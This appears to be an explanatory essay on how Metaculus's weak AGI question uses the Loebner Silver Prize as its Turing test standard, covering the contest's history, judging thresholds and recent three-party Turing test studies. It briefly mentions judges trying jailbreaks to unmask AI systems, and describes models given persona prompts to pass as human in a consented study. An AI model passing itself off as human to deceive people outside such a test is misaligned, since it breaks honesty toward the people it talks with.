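# The Loebner Prize criterion in Metaculus's question on weakly general AI

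## The Metaculus question and how it is meant to resolve

Metaculus is a website where members forecast future events, such as elections. It combines their forecasts into a single community prediction. For questions about dates, people usually quote the median of this prediction, the date that splits the forecast into two equally likely halves. Each question has written resolution criteria that determine its answer.

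On 18 January 2020 Metaculus opened question 3479, now worded "When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" and usually called the weak AGI question. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can reason and solve problems as broadly as people do, and "weakly" marks a modest version. To count, a system has to succeed at a Turing test, a language benchmark, a school exam and a video game. In the Turing test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a human. The question takes its standard for this test from the Loebner Silver Prize. No program ever won that medal, and the contest was last held in 2019, so it is hard to know what would count as passing. How much that matters depends on what else a system must do, who rules on the question, and how freely Metaculus can change the wording.

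*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* by Anthony (2020) gives only the author's first name. He is almost certainly Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who co-founded Metaculus. Forecasting closes on 1 January 2200, which is also the scheduled resolution date, so the question has no practical deadline. It stays open until a system qualifies or until Metaculus resolves it as ambiguous, which means closing it without an answer because the facts or the wording do not settle it.

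A full copy of Metaculus's wording survives from March 2023, attributed to Our World in Data as *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). In it, the question's author explains that he wanted to narrow down a "stunning diversity of opinion" among experts. In one survey he cites, half of the AI researchers gave even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth thought that even odds would not come until 2100 or later. In another, the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 2040 to well past 2100. Asking forecasters again would have helped only if they all meant the same thing by general AI, so he wrote a definition.

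### The four criteria

The Turing test has to be one "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize", and the system must pass it "reliably". The criterion doesn't specify the number of judges, the length of the conversation or the pass mark, so readers have to take these from the Loebner contest, which offered a one-time prize of $25,000 for a program that judges could not tell from a human in text conversation. It also gives no figure for "reliably". A single pass is presumably not enough, but it is unclear whether three passes in four would be. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranks this as the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one, in which the judge tries to make the machine fail and can change tactics when a question does not work.

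The language benchmark is the Winograd Schema Challenge, and the system must score 90% or more on a "robust version" of it. A Winograd schema is a sentence containing a pronoun that can only be interpreted using general knowledge. In "The jug would not go into the cupboard because it was too wide", the pronoun means the jug. If "wide" is replaced with "narrow", it means the cupboard, although the grammar is the same. Each pronoun has two candidates, so guessing scores about 50%. The original challenge had only a few hundred sentences, and researchers suspected that programs were relying on word associations, which is why a robust version is required. The question's author gives the example of Winogrande, a far larger collection from 2019 whose makers tried to filter out items that gave away the answer, but he accepts any comparable set on which people score above 90%.

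For the exam he chose the mathematics section of the SAT, which many American universities use in admissions. The system has to complete the full section of a paper from about 2015 to 2020 and reach the 75th percentile of that year's students, which in 2016 took 600 points on a scale from 200 to 800. It gets only images of the exam pages, so it has to read the graphs and diagrams itself. The 2023 text also required that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, though it allowed other collections of mathematics problems if they were "arguably distinct" from the SAT. This condition, presumably meant to stop a system from passing by recalling old papers, has since been removed.

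Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 Atari game in which the player explores an Aztec pyramid, collecting keys and avoiding skulls and snakes. AI researchers know it as a game that their early learning programs did badly at. Programs that learn by trial and error need points to tell good moves from bad, but this game gives the first points only after a long run of correct moves, so random play earns next to nothing. The criterion requires the system to learn the game from the screen and the standard controls, and to explore all 24 rooms, using the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. Developers can run the game at high speed but cannot give the system more practice. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, roughly a tenth of the 200 million that researchers customarily gave their Atari programs. In a discussion under Linch's *Some learnings I had from forecasting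 in 2020* (2020), the commenter jacobpfau called this criterion "quite important" and thought that without it the question would be far from AGI.

Anyone with an answer key and a clock could score the benchmark, the exam and the game, but the Turing test needs human participants. Someone has to choose them and set the test's length and rules.

The author describes all four tasks as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human", which is a little generous, since about three quarters of SAT candidates fall short of the score he asks for. The definition covers only those four tasks, so a system could meet it and still be useless at most office jobs. This is easy to misread. The Decoder, an AI news site, told its readers that weak general AI should be able to do all the tasks a typical graduate finds easy, which would be an enormous range of work.

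### One system for everything

What is supposed to make the four tasks add up to something general is the word "unified". A single software system has to meet all the criteria. The author's examples of unity are that it can explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd schema, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game. He adds that he is not after a talent for introspection. He wants to rule out a set of specialised programs that someone has "cobbled together" for the occasion. (The Decoder has this slightly wrong as well, with a system that can explain how it works.)

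The system that fools the judges must also be able to play Montezuma's Revenge and talk about what it is doing in the game. Without this requirement, a developer could pair a chatbot trained to imitate a person with a program trained only on that game and claim to have met both criteria.

It is less clear how unified the system must be. A language model could hand the game over to a separate game-playing program and then describe what that program did. It could report progress and name the objects on the screen, which would satisfy the author's examples, but this looks much like the arrangement he wanted to exclude. He also did not address the case of one model in two versions, one tuned for conversation and the other for games. A strict reader would count these as two systems, while a lenient one would point out that he only wanted "a single system applicable to many problems", and that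 a general model with light adjustments is closer to this than to a collection of specialised systems.

### Who decides, and which date counts

Under the 2023 text, the question can resolve in two ways. Someone can demonstrate directly that a system meets the criteria, or its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can meet them. The second route does not require the developers to have held a Turing test, even though the headline includes the word "tested". People only have to believe their claim that the system would pass.

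The question requires a system that exists, so a company cannot settle it by announcing that it could build one. This is an obstacle for the Turing test, because the assistants that companies sell to the public tend to reveal that they are not human. A judge who asks for instructions for a chemical weapon, for example, will get a polite refusal and a short lecture, which is not how most people talk. Developers could train a model to pass as a person, but until one of them does, the question's author has no system to assess, however capable the underlying model may be.

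The old limit on SAT exams in the training data had the opposite problem. A demonstration cannot show what a training set does not contain, so the developers' word was practically the only possible evidence. Companies rarely publish their training data, and they collect so much text from the internet that they might have struggled to say honestly that they had kept to the limit.

If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote. The author picks the experts himself, "in good faith", which gives one person a lot of discretion. But somebody has to have it when the criterion is as loose as the Turing test, and a named panel is better than an argument in the comments. Although the question runs to 2200, he did not set out who may raise a dispute, or what happens if he is no longer around to hear it.

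The question resolves to the first date on which a talk, press release, paper or other public report described the system and its capabilities, not the date of the panel's ruling, so the answer can lie in the past. If a company announces a model in March, an outsider gets it through all 24 rooms in August, and the panel accepts it in December, the date could be March or August. It depends on whether "its capabilities" means whatever the company chose to announce or the four abilities the question requires. August seems the better reading, since nobody had described the last of the four in March, but the wording does not settle it.

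### How the wording has changed

The question's terminology has changed. On 8 October 2020, in the same discussion under Linch's post, the commenter matthew.vandermerwe quoted the criteria at the time, which began by defining "an artificial general intelligence". By March 2023 the defined term was just "AI system", and the question was about a "weakly general" one. The title may have changed too. The December 2024 page is titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, but its web address is weak evidence of an earlier title containing "artificial general intelligence".

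The four criteria and the unity requirement had the same wording in 2023 as in 2020, so the renaming made the question no easier or harder. The new title does fit the criteria better. Under the old one, matthew.vandermerwe had complained that the criteria were far from what people normally mean by AGI and that he could not tell how many forecasters had read them. The most likely reason for the change is that Metaculus added a second, harder question on the "first general AI system", and "weakly" distinguishes the two. In October 2020 jacobpfau was already helping the forecaster Matthew Barnett draft a new question, which fits this explanation, but the timing is the only evidence for it.

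The change to the SAT criterion did alter what a system has to do. The limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data was there in October 2020 and in March 2023, and forecasters were still arguing about it in 2024, but by February 2026 it was gone. The limit was nearly impossible to check, so removing it made the criterion more workable. It also made the criterion easier to meet, which is awkward for anyone who had chosen a late date because of the limit. At the end of 2023, when somebody suggested a way around the limit, one forecaster said they would be very upset to lose on those grounds. A system that people ruled out in 2024 because of its training data could now qualify, and under the dating rule the question would then resolve to a date before the edit.

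The Loebner sentence did not change through all of this, even though by February 2026 the contest had been gone for more than six years and someone had edited the criterion two lines below. Perhaps the editor thought the wording was clear enough, or that the panel would resolve any ambiguity when the time came.

The question had not resolved by the second half of 2026. In June Metaculus listed it as open, with 617 comments. A later Metaculus listing, from some point between late July and late October, shows 682 comments and about 1,800 forecasters. Resolved questions in that listing appear with their answers, such as "no" on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI. The weak AGI question has only a forecast, with a median of 3 September 2027 and a lower quartile of 23 September 2026. If the listing is from October, forecasters had put a quarter of the probability on dates that had already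 passed. The dating rule may explain this, because the panel could still decide that a system announced earlier in the year had met the criteria all along.

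## What the Loebner silver medal required and how the contest ended

In 1990 the American businessman Hugh Loebner agreed with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, a research centre in Massachusetts, to pay for a yearly Turing test. The first took place in Boston in November 1991.

The Loebner Prize had three medals. The bronze, which came with a few thousand dollars, went each year to the most human-like program entered, "irrespective of how good it is in an absolute sense", according to the Loebner Prize website. The silver came with $25,000 and required a program to pass as human in text conversation. The gold came with $100,000 and required sound and vision as well, meaning the program also had to look and sound like a person (International Herald Tribune, 2001). No program ever won silver or gold, so every Loebner Prize winner named in the press won bronze, for beating the other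 programs. The 2017 winner, Steve Worswick's chatbot Mitsuku, fooled none of the judges.

The format changed a lot over the years. In 1991 the organisers thought the programs would be hopeless at open conversation, so they gave each terminal a single topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist who served as a referee that day, describes the contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Rented computers failed, which left six programs and only two confederates, the human participants. Each conversation was cut from about fifteen minutes to seven. Five of the ten judges classed the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, as human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so nonsense counted as staying on topic, and much of what it wrote was the judge's own words with the pronouns swapped. Three judges took one of the confederates for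 a machine, at least one because she knew too much about Shakespeare.

From 1995 the judges could talk about anything, but the time limit changed over the years. They had five minutes per contestant in 2003, and over twenty minutes for each pair of program and human from 2004 to 2007. In 2008 and 2009 they had five minutes to hold both conversations at once, and this rose to 25 minutes from 2010.

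### How many judges a program had to fool

The newsgroup post *Loebner Prize 2006 $2000 and a Bronze Medal* (2005) preserves Loebner's rules for the 2006 contest. Four judges each compared four programs with four human confederates, one pair at a time, and Loebner arranged the pairs so that every program met every judge once and every confederate once. For each pair, the judge divided 100 points between the two according to how human they seemed. The judge could not declare a tie, so one of them always got at least 51. A program scored one each time it got the larger share, and a score of two won silver. Loebner reasoned that two judges would then have independently found the program more human than two different people.

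The 2011 rules, which the linguist Dennis Baron quotes, also asked for two or more judges. The panel had four, according to the University of Exeter, which hosted the contest (*Exeter leads search for intelligent computer*, 2011).

In 2014 the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour (AISB) took over the contest and moved it to Bletchley Park. That May, Bletchley Park (2014) announced that silver would go to a program that could fool "a majority of judges". Ian Hocking, one of that year's four judges, wrote in Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?* that a program had to fool three of the four. But *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, which relies on an archived copy of AISB's contest page, gives the 2018 threshold as half. AISB may have raised the threshold and later lowered it, or both accounts from 2014 may be slightly wrong. Two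 out of four has better support, and it seems to have been the rule at the last judged contest.

Popular summaries describe the silver differently, as a prize for the first program that judges cannot distinguish from a real human and that can convince them the human is the program. This describes much the same ability as fooling half the judges, although it sounds stricter. In a paired test, a judge who picks the program as the human also picks the human as the program. Judges who cannot tell the two apart are guessing, so on average half of them will be wrong. However, only the rule about half the judges gives organisers a definite threshold for awarding the prize.

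### The 2018 final

The last judged contest began with a written round. Martin (2018) published the transcripts for AISB as *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts*. Eleven programs answered the same 20 questions, worth up to two points each, with no follow-ups. Mitsuku got full marks for answering "On the internet" when asked where one should look for love, but when asked for the third angle of a triangle, it replied that Earth is the third planet. The top four were Tutor with 27 points out of 40, Mitsuku with 25, Uberbot with 22 and Colombina with 21.

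These four programs went on to the final at Bletchley Park on 8 September, which had four judges, four confederates and four rounds. In each round, each judge had 25 minutes to question one program and one confederate by text message, and then had to decide which was the human. The judges switched to a different program and confederate for the next round, as they had in 2011, when every judge met every program and every confederate, according to the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011). Each program therefore received four verdicts, and two wrong ones would have won it the silver medal. No program won silver, and Mitsuku took another bronze.

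Four judges questioned each program for a total of 100 minutes over the day, and each judge had to start from scratch. They could ask whatever they liked and follow up any odd answer. They could not use typing rhythm as a clue, because in 2017 AISB had replaced a system that transmitted each letter separately with one that sent whole messages. In *turing test 2017 results* (2017), one contestant welcomed the change, although last-minute adjustments to the new interface left two of that year's four finalists unresponsive for half the contest. It is unclear whether the judges knew any of the confederates personally, which would have made it much harder for the programs to pass as human.

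Earlier finals were not close. In 2011 no program fooled any of the four judges or any of the four schoolboys on a junior panel, who had only ten minutes with each program.

### What a single medal could show

The best-known near miss came in October 2008 at the University of Reading, where the chatbot Elbot fooled three of twelve judges. The silver medal required fooling half the judges, as TechNewsWorld reported at the time, so Elbot was three short. Its judges also had only five minutes to share between the program and the human. One more judge would have taken Elbot past 30%, which many people treat as the pass mark for Turing's test. Turing had predicted in 1950 that by 2000 an average questioner would be wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes of conversation. *AISB Symposium on the Turing Test* reports that the organiser, Kevin Warwick, announced a target of 20% when he arrived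 and raised it to 25% later in the day.

With four judges and a threshold of two, luck would have played a much larger part. Suppose a program imitates humans perfectly, so each judge can only guess, and the judges decide independently. Their four verdicts then have 16 equally likely combinations. In one of these no judge is wrong, and in four exactly one judge is wrong. In the other 11 the program fools at least two judges, so it wins silver 69% of the time.

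Now take a program that fools each judge with probability 1/4, as Elbot did in its shorter test. The chance that it fools nobody is (3/4)⁴, or 32%. The chance that it fools exactly one judge is 4 × (1/4) × (3/4)³, or 42%. That leaves a 26% chance of silver for a program that three judges in four see through. The same calculation for other programs, and for the threshold that Hocking reported, gives:

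| Chance of fooling each judge | Wins silver if two of four are enough | Wins silver if it takes three of four |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 26% | 5% |
| 50% (perfect imitator) | 69% | 31% |
| 75% | 95% | 74% |

One silver medal would therefore have been fairly weak evidence. The perfect imitator is only 2.6 times as likely to win it as the program that fools one judge in four. If all four finalists were as weak as that program, and their results were also independent, at least one would reach the silver threshold in about 70% of contests.

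The Metaculus criterion requires a system that passes "reliably". A single win or loss cannot show whether a system does, since even a perfect imitator fails almost one time in three. If "reliably" means winning nearly every contest, perfect imitation is not enough. To win 95% of the time, a program has to fool judges three-quarters of the time, which means that they find it more convincingly human than the actual humans.

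A bigger panel would fix only part of this. With twelve judges and a threshold of six, the program that fools one judge in four would win about 5% of the time, but the perfect imitator would still win only 61% of the time. Real judges would also not be quite independent, because they would all probe the same program for the same weak points, which makes a single result even less informative.

### The critics

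Many AI researchers disliked the contest. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, called it a publicity stunt and offered a "Minsky Loebner Prize Revocation Prize" to anyone who could stop it. Loebner replied that this made Minsky a co-sponsor. Neil Bishop, quoted in Salon (2003), attributed the hostility to the fact that researchers like Minsky wanted machines that understood things and had little respect for programs that only mimicked people.

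Shieber argued that the contest had no clear purpose, that its design prevented any useful result, and that the technology was too far from the goal for a prize to help. He compared it with the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, which a British industrialist set up in 1959 and a team won in 1977. Shieber thought that prize worked because its purpose was clear and the task was just out of reach. In 1991 nobody was close to passing a Turing test, so entrants had more to gain from tricks. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then repeating questions, but both methods would have broken the rule against trickery.

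Loebner answered, in *why a loebner prize*, that his main purpose was to develop the Turing test. People had discussed the test for decades, but nobody had tried to hold one. This is a reasonable defence of the first contest, which exposed the problem with fixed topics, and dropping them in 1995 met that part of Shieber's objection. The defence is weaker for the twenty-odd contests that followed, since the questions used to select finalists in 2011 still included how many letters there are in "banana".

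The philosophers Luciano Floridi, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Matteo Turilli evaluated the 2008 contest and complained that poorly qualified judges were making rapid decisions. Judges had five minutes for two conversations, or about two and a half minutes each, which was enough for only a few questions. The move to 25 minutes in 2010 largely dealt with this. But the philosophers also objected that entrants relied on the simple tricks of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned people's statements back into questions, and extra time did not change what the contest rewarded. The 2017 contestant found that the finalists often scored a point in the written round with a stock reply to a keyword, even when they showed no more understanding of the question than his own program. Worswick himself pointed out that a chatbot that gives the population of Norway seems less human than one that says "no idea".

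In a letter to Salon in March 2003, Loebner told readers who doubted the Turing test as a measure of intelligence that it was "one measure". This modest claim fits the Metaculus question fairly well, since the test is one of its four criteria.

### How the contest ended

When AISB took over in 2014, Bletchley Park was supposed to be the contest's permanent home, but the arrangement lasted only five contests. Early in 2019 an organiser who signed himself Andrew, presumably Andrew Martin, told entrants on a chatbot forum that the traditional contest was over. In his post, *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)* (2019), he called the old format "unsustainable" because Bletchley Park attracted too little public attention to interest sponsors, and sponsorship had become essential. Money was probably short because Loebner, whose company had been a major sponsor, had died in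 December 2016, though Andrew did not say so. He also mentioned complaints about the contest's rules and software, and a wish for something livelier than a yearly meeting of the same few entrants.

He proposed replacing it with an exhibition. Anyone could still arrange a classic Loebner-style test there, and AISB would help find confederates, but it would offer no medals or prize money for the test. One developer in the thread still wanted the exhibition to include a contest, but one for the most natural conversation, without confederates. He wrote that "one might as well remove the curtains", because no chatbot had come close to lasting more than five questions without revealing that it was a chatbot.

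The exhibition ran from 12 to 15 September 2019 at Swansea University. According to AISB (2019), it showed 17 chatbots, drew more than 300 visitors and included workshops for over 200 schoolchildren. Members of the public chatted with the programs and voted, knowing they were machines. There were no confederates, and a vote for the most human-like chatbot is not a Turing test. A jury also voted for its favourites. Mitsuku won for the fifth time.

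Andrew had described the exhibition as an annual event, but there was no second one, and on 1 November 2020 BBC News reported the prize as defunct. AISB does not seem to have given a public reason for stopping altogether. The pandemic would have made a hands-on exhibition difficult that autumn, and the trouble with sponsors may have continued, but both explanations are guesses. The judged format had ended earlier, for reasons the organiser explained. The last final in which a program could have won silver took place sixteen months before Metaculus opened its question in January 2020.

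## What the criterion can mean without the contest

A qualifying system has to "reliably pass" a test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". Since the prize goes to programs, not tests, the author evidently meant a test that would earn a program the medal if it passed. The sentence can still be read in four ways. It could require an actual medal, a repeat of the last judged final from 2018, or any Turing test that is similar enough. Or it could require no test, only a judgement by the developers or the expert panel that the system would pass one.

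### An actual medal

The wording gives little support to the reading that a system must win the medal. The text that Our World in Data copied requires a system that is "able to" pass, which could be true before anyone had tested it. The phrase "of the type" also covers more than the contest's own tests. If the medal were necessary, the question could not resolve positively unless somebody revived the contest.

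Metaculus question 8025, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, did depend on the medal itself. Its date range began on 20 October 2021, so it probably opened around then, nearly a year after BBC News had reported the prize as defunct. The five forecasters' median date was in July 2031, and they put only 0.5% on a date after 2100. By the end of 2024 Metaculus had resolved the question as ambiguous, presumably because there was no contest left to award the medal.

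Metaculus left the weak AGI question open, although it names the same prize as question 8025, which was closed. This suggests that Metaculus does not think the criterion requires a real medal, but the evidence is weak, since whoever closed question 8025 may never have compared the two.

### A repeat of the 2018 final

In *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, posted on LessWrong in May 2023, the user hold_my_fish took the criterion to mean the contest's traditional format, with judges, and used the 2018 rules to work out what a system would have to do. This reading fits the criterion's wording well, since the 2018 rules were the last under which a program could have won silver.

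Anyone could repeat that final with four judges and four confederates. The other three programs are unnecessary, because each judge compares one program with one person at a time. Showing that a system passes "reliably" would take more finals. Twenty-five would produce 100 verdicts, enough to estimate how often the system fools a judge to within about ten percentage points. At 25 minutes per verdict, the questioning would take roughly 42 hours, which an AI company could easily pay for.

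*Human or Machine?* (2026) describes a Turing test with spoken dialogues, and its results suggest that the judges would have to be people. Human judges were right 73% of the time, while nine AI judges were right 45% of the time on average. The best AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 63% of the time.

### A comparable test

The criterion links to Metaculus question 73, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, for its meaning. The quotation marks around "silver" suggest that the word refers to a standard of difficulty rather than a medal. In December 2024 the question was closed to new forecasts and awaiting resolution, with the community prediction at 60% from 791 forecasters. It is unclear how Metaculus has resolved it since. A reasoned "yes" or "no" would be the best available guide to the criterion. A third Metaculus question, *How many years after the silver Turing Test is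 passed* (2020), is about how long AGI will take to follow, so it requires a date for when the test was passed.

If a similar test is enough, it should at least have judges compare a program with a person, which many recent experiments do not do. *Who are you?* (2026) summarises one in which more than 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with a single partner and then guessed whether it was human. They were right in 60% of their games against bots. A judge with only one partner has to rely on a general idea of how people write, without the real person a Loebner judge had for comparison.

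The closest published match to the Loebner format is an experiment by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, which was already under discussion in 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the full results. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the human.

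The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as a confederate, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. The AI systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, which tested whether judges could spot a weak program.

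The language models also needed written instructions, called a prompt. In the basic prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. They also included recent news and facts the other players would know, such as how much the study paid. A longer "persona" prompt added the character of a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this character after trying five prompts and seven models.

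With the persona, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the human in 73% of games. It did slightly worse with the students (69%) than with the Prolific group (76%). LLaMa with the persona won 56% overall, but only 45% among the students. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. GPT-4o, which had only the basic prompt, won 21%, slightly less than ELIZA's 23%.

Jones and Bergen then ran a longer test with 205 new Prolific participants, who had to use the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

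| | 2018 Loebner final | Jones and Bergen, shorter test | Jones and Bergen, longer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | One program and one human, by text | Same | Same |
| Time per pair | 25 minutes | Up to 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Judges | Four, "expert" according to hold_my_fish | Students and paid volunteers | Paid volunteers |
| Verdicts on the best program | 4 | 254 | 150 |
| Standard for passing | Fool two of four judges | Win rate not significantly below 50% | Same |
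| Best program | Mitsuku, no silver | GPT-4.5, 73% | GPT-5, 59% |

If GPT-4.5 had a 73% chance of fooling each Loebner judge, and the judges decided independently, it would win silver 94% of the time. Under the same assumption, GPT-5 would win silver 81% of the time at its rate in the longer test.

The contest's history partly supports this reading. In 2008 and 2009 the Loebner judges had five minutes to hold both conversations, almost exactly the format of the shorter test. With twelve judges and a threshold of six, as in 2008, GPT-4.5 would win silver about 98% of the time. It is hard to argue that a five-minute test is not "of the type" when the contest had used one. But anyone who looked up the rules when the question opened would have found the 25-minute version, so that is the more natural reading, though the wording does not rule out the five-minute one.

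### Would Loebner judges be harder to fool?

The 94% figure depends on the assumption that four contest judges would do no better than students and paid volunteers who had five minutes. There are several reasons to doubt this. In the shorter test, the typical conversation had only eight messages, so a judge sent each contestant about four. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

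Rapaport (2026), a philosopher and computer scientist, argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* that there is no single Turing test, only a variety of similar tests. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" with an ordinary person and "aggressive probing" by an expert. Most of Jones and Bergen's games look like friendly conversation, while hold_my_fish had aggressive probing in mind. Rapaport would rather ask whether any system has consistently passed many such tests with many judges, which is close to what "reliably" means in the criterion.

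*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) is harsher, dismissing the earlier passes as evidence only that developers can optimise a model for a very simple version of the test, at which human judges are poor. This goes too far for the later work, in which the judges caught ELIZA and the models without a persona most of the time, but they may well have missed things that a more determined judge would find.

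ELIZA's score also suggests that the Loebner judges were probably much stricter than Jones and Bergen's. In the 2011 Loebner final, no program fooled any of the four main judges. If there were four finalists, and each had ELIZA's 23% chance of fooling each judge, the chance of that result would have been only about 1.5%, and the finalists were presumably better than a chatbot from the 1960s. But changing expectations may explain part of the difference. Some of Jones and Bergen's judges picked ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect from an AI, and the judges in 2011 had no ChatGPT to compare the programs with.

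The evidence on whether practice helps judges is mixed. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran an online test with one partner at a time and found that people who had played more games, or knew more about language models, were better at detecting AI. In the later experiment, the number of games mattered in the Prolific group but not among the students, and knowledge of language models made no significant difference in either. But nobody told the judges after each round whether they had been right, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

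The most accurate judges were those who typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make the model drop its instructions. Few judges tried either tactic, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether the tactics worked or better judges happened to use them. A contest judge who had read the paper would certainly try both, and so would a developer preparing for the contest.

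More time may help the judges slightly. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa won 65% of games in the shorter test and 56% in the longer one, though the difference could easily be chance with samples of this size (about 140 and 150 games). LLaMa's overall win rate was 56% in both tests, but the longer test used only Prolific participants. GPT-5's lower score is harder to interpret, because GPT-5 is a different model from GPT-4.5.

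GPT-4.5 has a 73% chance of fooling each judge, and about 39% would be enough for an even chance of winning a single silver medal. But if "reliably" means winning 95% of the time, it would need about 75%, slightly more than it has. In May 2026, Jones and Bergen still listed expert judges, practice with feedback and tests of an hour or more as future work. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

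### A judgement that the system would pass

The question could resolve without a new Turing test, because it accepts a "confident credible statement" from the developers and sends disputes to its author and two AI experts. But whoever judges it would still have to decide which test to apply. They could conclude that GPT-5 would pass a 15-minute test with volunteers just by accepting a published result. To conclude that it would reliably win under the 2018 rules, they would have to guess how much harder those judges would be to fool, unless the developers had run such a test themselves.

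They would also have to decide whether a model with a persona prompt counts as an existing system. Jones and Bergen argue that the prompt does not undermine the result, since every AI system needs some instruction and ELIZA's behaviour also came from rules a person wrote. This seems fair by the contest's standards. Weintraub won in 1991 with a program built around whimsical conversation, and nobody expected the program to figure out how to seem human on its own.

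A prompt is also a small change compared with building a new program. Jones told his university that it was "relatively easy" to make these models indistinguishable from humans (UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*). The model stays the same, so it would probably still count as a single system. A strict panel might object that the developers had to tell it what a human sounds like. Bergen said that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how.

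It is unclear whether the question's author or a Metaculus moderator has ever ruled on the Loebner sentence in the comments, which numbered 565 in October 2025. Any such ruling has not been added to the criterion. Forecasters could also list factors they expected to move the date. Anthony's question page listed five that month, none of which concerned the Turing test. The two most popular were a war over Taiwan and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna.

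### Hardest criterion or already met?

hold_my_fish called the Loebner test the hardest of the four criteria. Metaculus forecasters at the time gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four by July 2024, and he found it hard to imagine how one could. He thought that a suitably trained GPT-4 could match people on the 20 written questions used to select finalists, but that the final was far beyond any existing chatbot. In his experience, even an inexperienced judge could usually tell a bot from a person in the two-minute game that 1.5 million people played. The game's results justify less confidence in judges, since players facing bots were right only 60% of the time.

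One commenter suggested imagining that AI had fully automated AI research by then, since it would soon be able to win the silver prize too. hold_my_fish replied that automating research was probably harder, because an AI can pass as human without being a genius researcher. He was right about July 2024, which passed without a resolution, but he wrote before any of the models that did well in the three-way test existed.

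Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, takes the opposite view. In February 2026 he posted that AI had met three of the four criteria, with GPT-4.5 passing the equivalent of the Loebner test (Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026)). He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd benchmark and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. He repeated the list in March, citing a post by Stefan Schubert, and pointed out that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT (Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026)). gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI* quotes his remark that "the labs could do the funniest thing right now", presumably meaning that one of them could train a model on the game and so meet the last criterion.

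Neither Blockchain.News nor gentic.news reports an argument from Mollick about the length of the test or the skill of its judges. He probably had Jones and Bergen's 73% result in mind. He is right that GPT-4.5 passed a test if any comparable one counts, but if the criterion means the 2018 final, that result makes a win plausible without establishing it.

His list also uses three different models, while the question requires one system to do everything. GPT-4.5 can no longer be tested on the other tasks, because OpenAI has withdrawn it. This problem is easier to resolve than the argument over judges, because GPT-5 has also passed the 15-minute test and a developer could try it on the exam, the benchmark and the game.

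## How the unclear criterion affects the forecast, and how other questions define the test

In the three years before Mollick repeated his list in March 2026, the median forecast date for weak AGI moved from January 2026 to April 2028, even though AI models improved greatly over that time.

### How the date moved

In early 2020 the median was 2050, though only about 20 people had forecast by then. By February 2021 it was 2036, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 2029 to 2059, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). The median then rose to October 2042 before falling to January 2026 in about twelve months. Both dates come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. That article probably dates from spring 2023, because it mentions the Microsoft researchers who saw a "glimpse of AGI" in GPT-4, a claim they published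 that March.

Metaculus's harder question on the "first general AI system", number 5121, is a useful comparison because it has no Loebner clause. The table gives the median for both questions.

| When | Weak AGI question | Question 5121 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| February 2021 | 2036 | – |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| About spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
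| December 2024 | May 2027 | – |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | February 2028 | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Late July to late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Small movements in the forecast probably mean little. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* recorded a forecast of September 2032 for question 5121 on 15 March 2026, only 17 days after Longterm Wiki had recorded April 2033.

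### Why it moved later

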